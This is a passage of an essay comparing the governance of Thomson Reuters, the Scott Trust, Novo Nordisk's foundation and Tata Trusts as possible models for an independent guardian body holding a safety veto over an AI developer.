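The founders share's power to decide any resolution is now close to dormant. According to Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), Woodbridge owns about 71 percent of the company, so nobody else can reach 30 percent unless Woodbridge sells shares or the company issues many new ones.

The trustees' other rights come mostly from contracts. The company must keep them informed about important matters that affect the Principles, and let them consult its board before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief. It must use its "best endeavours" to ensure compliance with the Principles, but its directors need only have "due regard" to them, as far as their other duties allow. The trustees also review how Woodbridge plans to vote on each shareholder resolution, and can demand that it vote consistently with the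 Principles.

There are between 14 and 18 trustees, who must meet at least twice a year. New trustees are proposed by a nomination committee, which includes five trustees, one of whom chairs it, two members of the company's board, and representatives of press associations. The trustees' chairman appoints two more committee members after consulting the European Court of Human Rights. The company can therefore influence the choice of trustees but cannot choose them alone. Stephen Toope, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge, became the trustees' chairman at the end of 2025 (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2026).

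The trustees meet twice a year, which may be enough to monitor the share register, and they also visit offices and have procedures for urgent threats. They have much less influence over daily management. In The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014), Ellemann-Jensen admitted that they lacked the power to get "strong and tough" with managers, and said their strength was in promoting attitudes. He thought they had succeeded in keeping senior editors close to the chief executive. The trustees had also debated for years, without reaching a conclusion, whether Breakingviews, the company's opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias.

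### Government contracts and AI tools

A recent dispute shows how little these powers affect ordinary business. Thomson Reuters sells CLEAR, a database that combines public and private records about people, to the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE. *The Risk Multiplier* (2026), a memo by BCGEU, a Canadian union that owns shares in the company, put the potential value of the active contracts at $60 million. Employees wrote to management asking it not to renew the ICE contracts, but the company renewed and expanded them. Billie Little, one of the organisers, has sued the company, alleging that it fired her for her role. The company has maintained that its products are not used for deportations.

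The union asked shareholders to vote in June 2026 for an independent assessment of the products' effects on human rights. The board opposed the proposal, which could not pass without Woodbridge's support, and shareholders rejected it, according to Quartr's *Thomson Reuters (TRI) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. The trustees' published powers do not let them cancel a customer's contract. They might have had some influence over the vote, since they can require Woodbridge to support the Principles. But the Principles do not mention human rights, so the trustees would have had to argue that the contracts threatened the company's integrity or independence. They do not seem to have made that argument publicly.

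AI products raise the same difficulty. Thomson Reuters now describes itself as a leading AI technology company and is building its own language model for legal work. BCGEU cites a Stanford study in which a third of the answers from one of the company's legal research tools contained a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement), though the company disputed the findings. Several trustees know the subject well. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* lists Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and Tim Gardam, who established the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Yet the trustees' published powers do not include a say over when such a tool is ready for lawyers to use.

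A guardian body with the same powers over an AI developer could stop a reckless rival from buying the company, or stop shareholders from removing safety from its charter. These protections are valuable and require little technical knowledge. But the existing owners and managers could still train and release a dangerous model without the guardian's approval.

A drafter could add protections for an AI developer's safety testing team, modelled on the trustees' rights over the newsroom. The developer could need the guardian's consent to sell, close or sharply cut the team, much as Thomson Reuters needs consent to sell Reuters News. The guardian could also have a veto over the dismissal of the team's head, which would be stronger than the trustees' right to consult the board about the editor-in-chief. Neither right would stop a training run, but together they would make it harder for managers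 to remove the people most likely to warn the guardian that it should stop one.

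## The Scott Trust as sole owner of the Guardian

The Reuters trustees let Thomson take control partly because they believed Reuters could no longer afford to stay independent. The Scott Trust is better protected against that argument because it has investments worth about £1.35 billion to cover the Guardian's losses. It also owns every share in the newspaper's publisher, so nobody can buy control without its agreement.

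### How the family gave the paper away

C.P. Scott edited the Guardian, then called the Manchester Guardian, for 57 years and came to own it. He died in 1932, and his son Edward, who had succeeded him as editor, died in a boating accident less than four months later. Edward's brother John, the business manager, bought Edward's shares and became the only holder of ordinary shares in the paper (Rylands Collections, *The Sons of C.P. Scott, and The Scott Trust*, 2017). The two deaths brought heavy death duties, a tax on estates, and John's death would bring more, which might have forced his heirs to sell the paper.

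In 1936 John Scott transferred all his ordinary shares to a trust and kept no financial interest. The seven trustees included his son, his nephew and the editors of the Manchester Guardian and the Manchester Evening News. Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor from 1995 to 2015, points out in Prospect magazine that the family could have sold the paper to a press baron such as Lord Beaverbrook and become multimillionaires.

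The trust deed protected the character of the paper and the use of its profits. The trustees had to see that the paper continued "in the same spirit as heretofore". *The Guardian*, a short history on Joseph Camilleri's website, quotes a rule that any profits available for dividends must go into reserves and improving the newspapers. The rule on profits was easy to check, but "heretofore" left each generation to decide what the spirit of the paper was. That suits a newspaper, which has to change with its readers, but it would suit a safety veto badly, because past practice would give the veto's holder little guidance on a new kind of model.

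John Scott at first had the sole right to appoint trustees. He gave up that right in 1948, when a new trust replaced the original after a change in the law seemed to expose it to tax. From then on the trustees chose their own successors. They also had some freedom to restate their purpose, and in 1992 they declared that the Guardian should be "a profit-seeking enterprise" as well as a liberal newspaper without party affiliation.

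The legal form changed again in 2008, because a trust that would eventually expire could not protect the newspaper in perpetuity. *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008) quotes the Trust's explanation that a non-charitable trust has a finite lifespan and a limited company does not. The trustees therefore moved the assets to a new company, the Scott Trust Limited, whose directors are still called trustees. Its constitution bars dividends, and the Trust said that the core purpose "cannot be altered or amended". That may be slightly too strong, since British company law normally lets all of a company's members, acting together, change even an entrenched rule, but an ordinary majority of trustees can no longer rewrite the purpose.

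The company's main object is to secure the Guardian's finances and editorial independence. The company also promotes press freedom and liberal journalism more widely, but only when this is consistent with the main object. The Reuters principles were not ranked, so the trustees had to choose between independence and resources. The Scott Trust's ranking avoids that difficulty, but it left the Observer, the Guardian's sister paper, with much weaker protection.

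### Choosing the trustees and the editor

Nobody outside the Trust elects its board. Under the governance framework published by the Scott Trust (2025), a board committee recommends new members, who serve for five years and can usually serve five more. Serving more than ten years requires exceptional circumstances and the votes of 75 percent of the other members, though a member of the Scott family may serve for twenty years. One seat is reserved for a working Guardian journalist, whom the board appoints after an advisory staff vote. That journalist owes a duty to the Trust and does not represent colleagues.

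The Trust advertises for its chair, who must have substantial experience of journalism and be "a person of bravery and integrity". The appointment needs the written approval of at least 75 percent of the directors, "including" the editor-in-chief, which seems to give the editor a veto over the head of the body that can dismiss her. The Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2018) lists the company's chief executive as a board member, but his successor attends only by invitation and cannot vote. An AI developer could copy this by keeping its chief executive off the guardian body while giving its head of safety a seat.

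Unlike the Reuters trustees, who can only consult the company's board about the editor-in-chief, the Scott Trust appoints the Guardian's editor, sets her salary and can remove her if she fails to serve its purpose. Otherwise it leaves editorial judgment to her. Guardian Media Group, the operating company, runs the business, and the Trust settles any dispute that the editor and the company cannot resolve. In his centenary essay, *A Hundred Years*, Scott (1921) wrote that the editor and business manager should march hand in hand, with the editor "just an inch or two in advance".

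The Trust also approves the group's three-year plan and annual budget. A sale of a significant part of the Guardian, a merger or a material change to its business model needs the support of 75 percent of the trustees. The Trust already has the votes to stop its subsidiary from doing any of these things, so the higher threshold restrains the trustees by making it harder for a bare majority to dispose of what they are supposed to protect.

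### Paying for independence

Whoever covers a newspaper's losses can usually influence the paper. For decades the Scott Trust dealt with this problem by owning profitable businesses alongside the Guardian. In a foreword to a booklet edition of Scott's essay, Liz Forgan, then the Trust's chair, wrote that the commercial group's profits guaranteed the Guardian's future. In 2008 the group also owned part of Emap, a publisher for business readers, and half of Auto Trader, which advertises used cars.

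The trustees gradually turned these businesses into investments. In 2010 the group sold 31 regional titles and the Manchester Evening News, which had been one of the family's two papers in 1936. In 2014 it sold its 50.1 percent stake in Auto Trader for £619 million, which brought its cash and investments to more than £850 million. The Guardian then depended on the trustees not spending this money too quickly, rather than on the used-car market.

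The Scott Trust's fund fell from £838 million in July 2015 to £740 million in January 2016, and at that pace it would have run out in less than four years. Guardian Media Group announced plans to cut 250 jobs and break even within three years. The fund had recovered to £1.01 billion by April 2018 and stood at about £1.24 billion in April 2023.

The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) gives the fund's value and the cash that the business consumed in each of the next two years. Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, adds the latest value of the fund and reports that losses have continued to fall. Dividing the fund by the annual loss gives a rough number of years it would last if the investments earned nothing:

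| Year to March | Endowment | Cash loss | Years of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £1,274.9 million | £36.5 million | 35 |
| 2025 | £1,246.3 million | £24.3 million | 51 |
| 2026 | £1,350 million | below £24.3 million | more than 55 |

The fund should last much longer than this, because its managers aim to earn 5 percent a year above inflation, according to the Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report* (2025). On £1.35 billion that would be about £67 million a year, more than twice the recent losses. The managers will not meet this target every year. In the year to March 2025 the fund shrank by £28.6 million, slightly more than the business used, so the investments must have contributed roughly nothing after other costs.

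### The Observer

*The Observer*, founded in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper and had belonged to the group since 1993. In 2024 the trustees considered selling it to Tortoise Media, a loss-making start-up founded by James Harding, a former editor of *The Times*, and Matthew Barzun, a former American ambassador to London. The sale needed the approval of 75 percent of the trustees (Ponsford, 2024, *Scott Trust appoints new member as it nears crucial Observer sale decision*).

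The new member was Jonathan Paine, a former investment banker. His arrival increased the board from eleven to twelve, which raised the number of opponents needed to block the sale from three to four. Under the Trust's framework, the board should include financial expertise, which may fully explain the choice. A drafter could still prevent such suspicion by barring appointments to a guardian body while a reserved matter is before it, or by letting only existing members vote on that matter.

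Journalists at both papers went on strike for 48 hours in early December, and the trustees approved the sale the same week. Laura Davison of the National Union of Journalists called the timing "particularly shabby", according to ABC News' *Sale of UK's Observer, world's oldest Sunday newspaper*. A second round of strikes followed, but the Trust confirmed on 18 December that it had sold the paper.

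Tortoise paid an undisclosed price in cash and shares for the Observer. ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* reports that the Trust took a 9 percent stake in Tortoise and put in £5 million of a planned £25 million investment. Tortoise promised to keep the Sunday print edition, build up the Observer's website and honour the Trust's liberal values in its editorial code. It also agreed to buy printing, distribution and marketing services from the Guardian's group for five years. The Trust received seats on Tortoise's editorial and commercial boards.

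The trustees argued that the Guardian was expanding abroad and online, while the Observer had little digital presence of its own and needed an owner prepared to invest in one. Katharine Viner, the Guardian's editor and a trustee, publicly supported the deal. The trust's legal object also favoured the trustees, because it requires them to preserve the Guardian, with liberal journalism elsewhere only a secondary aim.

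The trustees' critics doubted that a small, loss-making company was a safer home for the Observer than a trust with £1.3 billion. Press Gazette reported that 26 prominent former writers for the two papers had expressed "horror" at the Trust's conduct, and that there were questions about the sale, including why there was only one bidder. Rusbridger, who had been due to chair the Trust before he resigned from it in 2016, thought the way the trustees made the deal had caused much of the anger. Journalists who had worked together for more than thirty years had no meaningful say in their separation, which he felt was hardly "in the same spirit as heretofore". This seems to me the critics' better argument, because the trustees' duty to have regard to past practice covers more than finances. But that duty gave the staff no way to stop the sale.

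The sale of the Observer was completed in April 2025. According to Ponsford (2026), group revenue still rose 2 percent to £282 million in the year to March 2026, despite the loss of about £18 million in annual print revenue from the Observer. Online readers paid £126 million of the total, up 17 percent. Editorial staff fell from 913 to 865, partly because of redundancies and transfers linked to the sale. The company has since announced plans for about 55 new jobs in Britain, the United States and Australia (Tobitt 2026, *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push*).

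The Observer's prospects are harder to judge. Tortoise has to build an online readership for a paper that had always relied on the Guardian's website. Until about 2030, it can buy printing and distribution from the Observer's former owner. How the paper does after that agreement ends will be a better test of the trustees' decision than its first two years.

### What ownership and an endowment buy

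The Trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, calls its ownership "a structural guarantee of independence" in a New Year message from the Scott Trust (2026). It does guarantee independence from outside investors, because no shareholder can demand dividends, sue over a poor return or accept a takeover bid. The arrangement may also bring in money. The Guardian's chief executive, Anna Bateson, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its nonprofit structure had helped to attract American donors, who supply about 70 percent of its US revenue.

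The same arrangement leaves few ways to correct the trustees, who choose their successors and answer to no shareholder. Staff can strike and readers can stop paying, but the strikes did not prevent the Observer sale, and the number of regular digital supporters rose by 116,000 the following year. Customers would be an even weaker check on the guardian of an AI developer, since many would want the new model that a pause would delay.

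The Trust's purpose is also easier to reconcile with ownership than a safety purpose would be. Its trustees have to keep the Guardian publishing, so they and the managers usually want the same thing, whereas a trust that owned an AI company to keep its work safe may have to damage that company.

An endowment of this size also could not fund a leading AI developer through a long pause. Suppose the developer spends $10 billion a year more than it earns, much of it on computing power. The Scott Trust's roughly $1.7 billion fund would cover that gap for about nine weeks. To cover it for 55 years, as the Scott Trust could for the Guardian, a similar trust would need $550 billion.

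Funding the guardian's own independence costs far less. The Scott Trust paid its trustees a total of £214,000 in the year to March 2025, excluding the editor's salary. An AI developer's guardian would need much more, to hire technical staff, outside testers and lawyers. A $200 million fund earning 5 percent a year would provide $10 million annually, which the developer could not cut after an unwelcome decision. The fund should hold none of the developer's shares, to avoid the conflict of interest that foundation owners face.

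## Novo Nordisk's foundation and its majority of the votes

The Scott Trust could not pay for a leading AI developer, but a guardian body can control a company without supplying most of its capital. Outside investors own about 72 percent of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, but a foundation has 77 percent of the votes. In autumn 2025 the foundation used that majority to replace most of the board, 24 days after its talks with the board had publicly failed.

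### Two classes of share

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company, which controls Novo Nordisk. The foundation controls Novonesis, a biotechnology company, through the same chain, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. The foundation also gives grants for medical research and humanitarian work. Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, put its total assets at €93 billion in a talk to a Danish conference, *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital* (2026).

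Novo Nordisk has two classes of share. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which do not trade, and anyone can buy B shares in Copenhagen or New York. Both classes receive the same dividend, but an A share has ten times as many votes. Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025) gives the totals, from which the percentages follow:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
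|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,074,872,000 | 100 | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| B | 3,390,128,000 | 10 | 75.9% | 24.0% |

Novo Holdings also owns B shares worth about 4 percent of the capital. In round numbers, 24 of every 100 shares are A shares and 76 are B shares. If each B share counts as one vote and each A share as ten, there are 316 votes. The foundation has 240 votes through its A shares and four through its B shares, for a total of 244, or 77 percent. Sørensen's figures for March 2026 were 28.1 percent of the capital and 77.1 percent of the votes.

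This structure lets Novo Nordisk raise a lot of money by issuing shares. The company could more than triple the number of B shares before the A shares lost their majority of the votes. The founders of an AI developer could use the same structure to sell most of the company while leaving a guardian in control.

The foundation can elect directors by a simple majority, but according to Novo Nordisk's annual report, changing the company's articles takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting. The foundation has only 28 percent of the capital, so if it alone supported a change, holders of more than 14 percent could block it by attending and voting against it. A guardian in this position could replace the whole shareholder-elected board and still lack the votes to give itself a new veto. Founders who want a safety veto should therefore write it into the charter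 before they sell the shares.

### What the foundation must do

The first purpose listed in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk, Novonesis and other companies in which Novo Holdings has a large stake or influence. Support for medical research, diabetes hospitals and humanitarian causes comes after that.

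The foundation may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings, and it must prevent Novo Holdings from selling the A shares. It must also vote against any proposal to narrow the companies' stated objects, unless two-thirds of its own board and the Danish authorities have approved the change. Without those approvals, it would have to oppose a proposal from other shareholders to amend Novo Nordisk's objects so that the company permanently gave up a line of business.

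The foundation must keep control, with one exception. It may give up its majority in a merger or a new issue of shares if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board must agree, and so must the state authority that supervises foundations. This exception makes sense for a drug company, but it would be risky in an AI developer's charter, because a company that had paused while its rivals carried on could nearly always argue that it needed a merger to stay competitive.

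The foundation's board largely chooses its own members. Members elected under the charter serve one-year terms and pick new members by a two-thirds vote. The employees' representatives take no part in those nominations. Changing the foundation's purposes requires a unanimous board.

### The lost lead in obesity drugs

In 2016 Novo Nordisk looked like a good example of foundation ownership. *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk* (Thomsen, 2016) found that the company had outperformed its closest rivals, including Eli Lilly, and asked how far foundation ownership explained its success. The weight-loss drug Wegovy, launched in 2021, then made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company for a time.

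But Novo Nordisk could not make enough Wegovy to meet demand. American compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs themselves, filled part of the gap with cheap copies, and Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk with a rival drug, Zepbound. By October 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by two-thirds from their 2024 peak, according to Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen.

In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. On the same day Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined its board as a non-voting observer. These changes followed discussions that the foundation had started with the company, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Over the summer Sørensen pressed for a quicker choice of successor.

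The board chose Maziar Mike Doustdar, the head of international operations, in late July. The company issued a profit warning the same day, and its shares fell by as much as 30 percent. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* reports that in September Doustdar announced plans to cut about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs and save roughly $1.2 billion a year.

The observer's seat is worth copying. It let the foundation's chair attend board meetings starting five months before the foundation acted against the board, so he could judge the directors' performance without relying on the company's public statements. An AI developer's guardian could ask for the same seat so that it could hear directors discuss test results without becoming responsible for their decisions.

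### How seven directors came to leave

The foundation and the board then disagreed about who should sit on the board. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that they had failed to agree and that shareholders would meet on 14 November to elect new directors. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for re-election. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, stayed on, as did the four directors elected by employees.

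In his statement, Lund cited the foundation's voting majority as one reason for calling the meeting. The foundation never had to vote anyone out, because the directors knew it had enough votes to remove them.

The foundation nominated Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong, the chair of Novonesis, as vice chair, along with three other candidates. One of the three, Mikael Dolsten, a former head of research at Pfizer, withdrew the day before the meeting. Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025) attributes his withdrawal to personal circumstances unrelated to the company or the foundation. The foundation did not propose a substitute, and shareholders elected the other four.

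The company's rules require between three and five weeks' notice of a shareholder meeting, so 24 days was close to the minimum. At Tarn, the imaginary AI developer whose guardian saw alarming results on day 40 of a 90-day training run, the same process would have replaced the board on day 64. That might be soon enough, but only if the guardian skipped the negotiations that came first in Denmark.

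### The case for the overhaul and the objections

Sørensen argued that the old board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market and to make managers respond. The company had kept hiring as it grew and then had to dismiss thousands of people, which he called "a huge failure". According to *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025), he told analysts that he and the board had disagreed about "speed and scope". The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) added that the market was moving so fast that new directors should not have to wait for the annual meeting in March.

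Lund's side valued continuity, and he told shareholders that the two boards had also failed to agree on "governance principles". The foundation's own statement helps his case a little, because it fully supported the board's choice of Doustdar and the September job cuts. The foundation was therefore replacing directors whose two most recent big decisions it endorsed. They may have made those decisions only because the foundation was pushing them, but it is still hard to see why the last changes could not wait four months.

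Many outsiders objected more to Sørensen's two jobs than to the new strategy. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but stayed chair of the foundation, which made him the first person to lead both the foundation and Novo Nordisk. Evan Seigerman, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, said the foundation now had "carte blanche to do whatever they want". Mikael Bak, the head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, argued that foundation ownership works only if the foundation keeps its distance and an independent board supports the chief executive. He wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Rajesh Kumar of HSBC compared the foundation to an activist investor, which buys into a company to force changes.

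Some investors were more forgiving. Markus Manns of Union Investment, which owned shares in the company, listed several strategic mistakes by the old leadership and thought shareholders might temporarily accept weaker governance in return for a strong board.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes, as Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported. The new board still won more than 90 percent approval, but that is very weak evidence of what outside investors wanted. If half of the votes that the foundation did not control were cast, as many as 78 percent of those could have gone against the new directors and the result would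 still have been 90 percent in favour.

The new board was also less independent than Danish guidelines recommend. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025* counts only two of the five shareholder-elected directors as independent, while the guidelines call for at least half. One of the two was de Jong, whose other company, Novonesis, is also controlled by the foundation. He met the formal definition of independence, but an AI developer's charter should probably use a stricter one that excludes anyone who owes another important job to the guardian.

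Sørensen promised that the arrangement would be temporary. Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy* (2025) reported that he planned to stay for two or three years, said he wanted to make himself "redundant as quickly as possible", and expected the foundation to return to arm's length once he had a successor. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reported that he also told investors the foundation did not want to be this involved in the long term. Outside shareholders cannot enforce that promise, because the foundation alone has enough votes to re-elect him every year.

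### The company since the overhaul

The annual meeting on 26 March 2026 re-elected Sørensen and added three directors, Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. Novo Nordisk's governance page now lists five of the eight shareholder-elected directors as independent, so the company kept its promise to restore an independent majority. Poul Weihrauch joined as an observer with a view to election in 2027. By the March meeting the company employed about 68,800 people, nearly 10,000 fewer than at the November meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

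The management has changed almost as much as the board. In November 2026 the company named a replacement for its finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, who is leaving after 27 years. By Jeppesen and Vestergaard's count in *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (2026), he is the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. In October, Lundbeck, another Danish drugmaker, nominated Jørgensen, the former chief executive, as its chair.

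The new leadership has moved faster and put more effort into selling directly to patients who pay for their own medicine. It tried to buy Metsera, an obesity drug developer, but lost to Pfizer. Its biggest success so far is a pill version of Wegovy, which reached American patients less than a year before November 2026. The pill brought in DKK 5.4 billion in the third quarter, as much as in the first half of the year, according to B.T.'s *Wegovy-pillen har overpræsteret for Novo* (2026).

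In that quarter, Novo Nordisk's adjusted operating profit rose 27 percent at constant exchange rates, according to its *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. Without the adjustments, operating profit fell 9 percent because the company wrote down DKK 8.7 billion on an experimental drug and on manufacturing. The company now expects adjusted sales for the year to be between 2 percent lower and 2 percent higher, after earlier warning of a fall of up to 6 percent. Its shares rose 4.5 percent on the news, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026).

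It is hard to say how much credit the foundation deserves for this recovery. Drugs take years to develop, so the old board must have overseen most of the work on the pill, and it also appointed Doustdar and backed his job cuts. The foundation may have made all of this happen sooner, but the company might have had much the same year under Lund's board with a few new members.

### Has a foundation ever forced a profitable restraint?

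The foundation's control was real, and within about six months the company had a new chief executive and a new board. But the foundation removed the directors for reacting too slowly to a competitor. If an AI developer's board held back a model for safety testing while a rival took its customers, a guardian with this foundation's charter might see the same failing and replace the directors with less cautious ones.

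The timing is also discouraging, because the foundation intervened openly only after the shares had fallen. It had the same voting majority during the boom, when the company was hiring the people it later dismissed, and Kutay was already on the board. If the foundation tried to slow the expansion then, it did not do so publicly. The holder of a safety veto might need to act earlier, to stop a model that was selling well and had not yet hurt anyone.

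There seems to be no well-documented case of a foundation owner forcing a company to give up a profitable product or activity because it might harm the public. Novo Nordisk's shareholders once voted on something close to this, a shareholder's proposal that the company cut the price of insulin and other products whenever its return on equity went above 7 percent. The voting record in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Novo Nordisk A/S* shows that the board recommended voting against the proposal and that the Norwegian fund did so. The foundation had enough votes to pass an ordinary resolution alone, but nothing suggests that it backed this one.

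The lack of a public record is weak evidence, since a foundation's chair could privately talk a chief executive out of a risky product. Foundations do give up some money for their principles. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can't sell its A shares at any price. But that restriction protects the company's independence, which managers usually welcome, whereas they would lose something from a pause in development.

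A pause would also cut the foundation's income, although it would still have income from its other investments. Novo Nordisk's dividend for 2025 was DKK 11.70 a share, or roughly DKK 14.7 billion on the foundation's holding.

Drug companies may also offer few examples of this kind of restraint. Regulators decide whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, so the foundation rarely has to. A dangerous drug would also hurt Novo Nordisk through lawsuits and lost sales, so the foundation's duty to give the company a stable basis could itself justify withdrawing the drug. An AI model, however, might do most of its damage to people who had never dealt with its developer. If the guardian's charter required it only to look after the company, it would have little reason to consider that damage.

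## Tata Trusts and the directors who can block a board decision

At Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups, directors chosen by charitable trusts can block board decisions. The trusts choose a third of the board, and any decision made by majority vote also needs the support of most of their directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could replace Novo Nordisk's directors but had no such veto. India's Supreme Court upheld the Tata arrangement in 2021. In September 2026 the trusts' two directors split on a resolution, the board treated it as passed anyway, and the trusts have gone to court to overturn it.

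### Two counts for every vote

Tata Sons is a holding company that controls the Tata group's operating companies, including Tata Steel, Tata Motors and Tata Consultancy Services. The Supreme Court of India's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v. Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd* records that charitable trusts own about 66 percent of Tata Sons and use their income for education, health, livelihoods and the arts. The Shapoorji Pallonji Group, controlled by the Mistry family, owns about 18 percent. Tata operating companies and a few individuals own most of the rest.

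The trusts' power comes from the company's articles of association. Shareholders adopted Articles 104B and 121 on 13 September 2000. On 9 April 2014 they amended Article 121 and added Article 121A.

Under Article 104B, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust jointly nominate a third of the directors, and can remove and replace them, as long as the Tata trusts together own at least 40 percent of the ordinary shares. If the two trusts disagree about a nominee, their trustees vote as a single group and the majority wins.

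Under Article 121, a board decision that needs a majority of the directors also needs "the affirmative vote of a majority" of the trust nominees present. The same sentence gives the chairman a casting vote if there is "an equality of votes", but it does not specify which votes, and this omission caused the trouble in 2026.

Article 121A lists matters that managers must bring to the board:

- the five-year strategy and the annual business plan
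- borrowing that takes the company's debt above twice its net worth
- investments of more than 1 billion rupees (roughly $11 million) outside the annual plan
- any issue of new shares
- sales or pledges of shares in Tata companies outside the annual plan
- anything that affects the trusts' shareholding or rights
- how Tata Sons votes at the shareholder meetings of its main companies.

The veto under Article 121 covers anything the board decides by majority, not only the matters on this list. The Shapoorji Pallonji Group later asked the Supreme Court to confine the veto to the listed matters. The list is meant to stop managers from making important decisions without bringing them to the board, where the nominees can vote on them.

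Suppose Tata Sons has nine directors, three of them trust nominees, and the board votes on borrowing money to buy a shipyard. The six other directors and one nominee vote yes, and two nominees vote no. The purchase fails despite the seven-to-two vote, because Article 121 requires the support of a majority of the nominees present. It would pass if one of the two opponents voted yes, or if both missed the meeting. The three nominees could not approve a purchase on their own, because the other six directors could outvote them.

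The veto used to be stronger because the article required every nominee to agree, according to the trusts' lawyer, Abhishek Manu Singhvi, quoted in *No relief for Tata Trusts* (Joshi, 2026). The 2014 amendment presumably changed the requirement to a majority.

### The removal of Cyrus Mistry

Ratan Tata chaired Tata Sons for 21 years and stepped down in 2012. A committee of the trusts' nominees chose his successor, Cyrus Mistry, the first chairman from outside the Tata family. The board made Ratan Tata chairman emeritus, and he continued to lead the trusts.

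Mistry and Tata came to disagree about how much the trusts should know and decide before the board met. Emails from 2013 on show Mistry struggling to understand how the trusts reached their positions. In May 2016 he sent Tata a draft "governance framework" that would have defined the trustees' role. Tata Sons later complained that Mistry had been reluctant to accept the trusts' rights under the articles.

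Both sides had a grievance over a deal that June. Tata Power, one of the operating companies, signed papers to acquire Welspun, an energy business, on 12 June, but Tata Sons' board did not discuss the acquisition until 29 June. The trust nominees left that meeting to take instructions from Ratan Tata, which Mistry's side saw as proof that the real decisions were made outside the boardroom. The first tribunal to hear the case blamed Mistry, because Article 121A required the acquisition to go to Tata Sons' board before Tata Power committed to it. A guardian body's directors would be in the same position as the trust nominees if they first heard of a large training run after it had started.

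On the morning of 24 October 2016, the trusts decided to remove Mistry. Tata asked him to resign, and that afternoon the board replaced him with Tata as interim chairman. Tata Sons said Mistry had lost the confidence of seven of its nine directors. It cited poor investment discipline, slow execution and a conflict of interest over contracts that went to his family's companies. Yet a board committee had praised his performance in June, and three of the directors who voted against him had joined only in August.

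An ordinary majority of the board was enough to remove Mistry as chairman, so his removal did not depend on the special voting rule. He remained a director until shareholders voted him out on 6 February 2017, after his angry letter to the board reached the press.

### Three rulings on the veto

Two companies in the Shapoorji Pallonji Group complained to the National Company Law Tribunal that the majority had oppressed minority shareholders. The tribunal rejected the complaint on 9 July 2018. It reasoned that the trusts, as owners of two-thirds of the shares, could normally choose most of the board, so a right to choose only a third of it, even with a veto, restricted their power.

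The appeal tribunal reversed this on 18 December 2019, declaring Mistry's removal illegal and restoring him as chairman for the rest of his term. It said it could not strike down articles that the shareholders had agreed to, but it ordered Ratan Tata and the nominees to stop deciding matters before the board did. Under that order, the nominees would have kept their veto, but the trusts could no longer have settled in advance how to use it.

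The Supreme Court set aside that decision on 26 March 2021. It pointed out that the appeal tribunal had reinstated Mistry without being asked to, even though his term had expired in March 2017. On the veto, it reasoned that Mistry and his father could not call the rules oppressive after accepting them, since his father had attended the meeting that adopted Articles 104B and 121 and Mistry himself had been a party to the 2014 changes.

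The Shapoorji Pallonji Group weakened its case by changing its demands. It first asked the court to delete the article, then to delete only the requirement for the nominees' votes. By the final appeal, it would accept a veto over the matters in Article 121A if its own nominees got one too. The judges questioned how the group could object to the veto in principle but accept it if shared.

The judges thought it normal for an institution that owns shares to consult before board meetings and form a view on the agenda. This part of the ruling is useful to a guardian body because its nominees will often need technical advice before they vote.

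### The nominee's two duties

Mistry's side had a more difficult argument about loyalty. India's Companies Act requires every director to act in good faith for the company and to exercise independent judgment, and a director who votes as a trust wishes might be doing neither.

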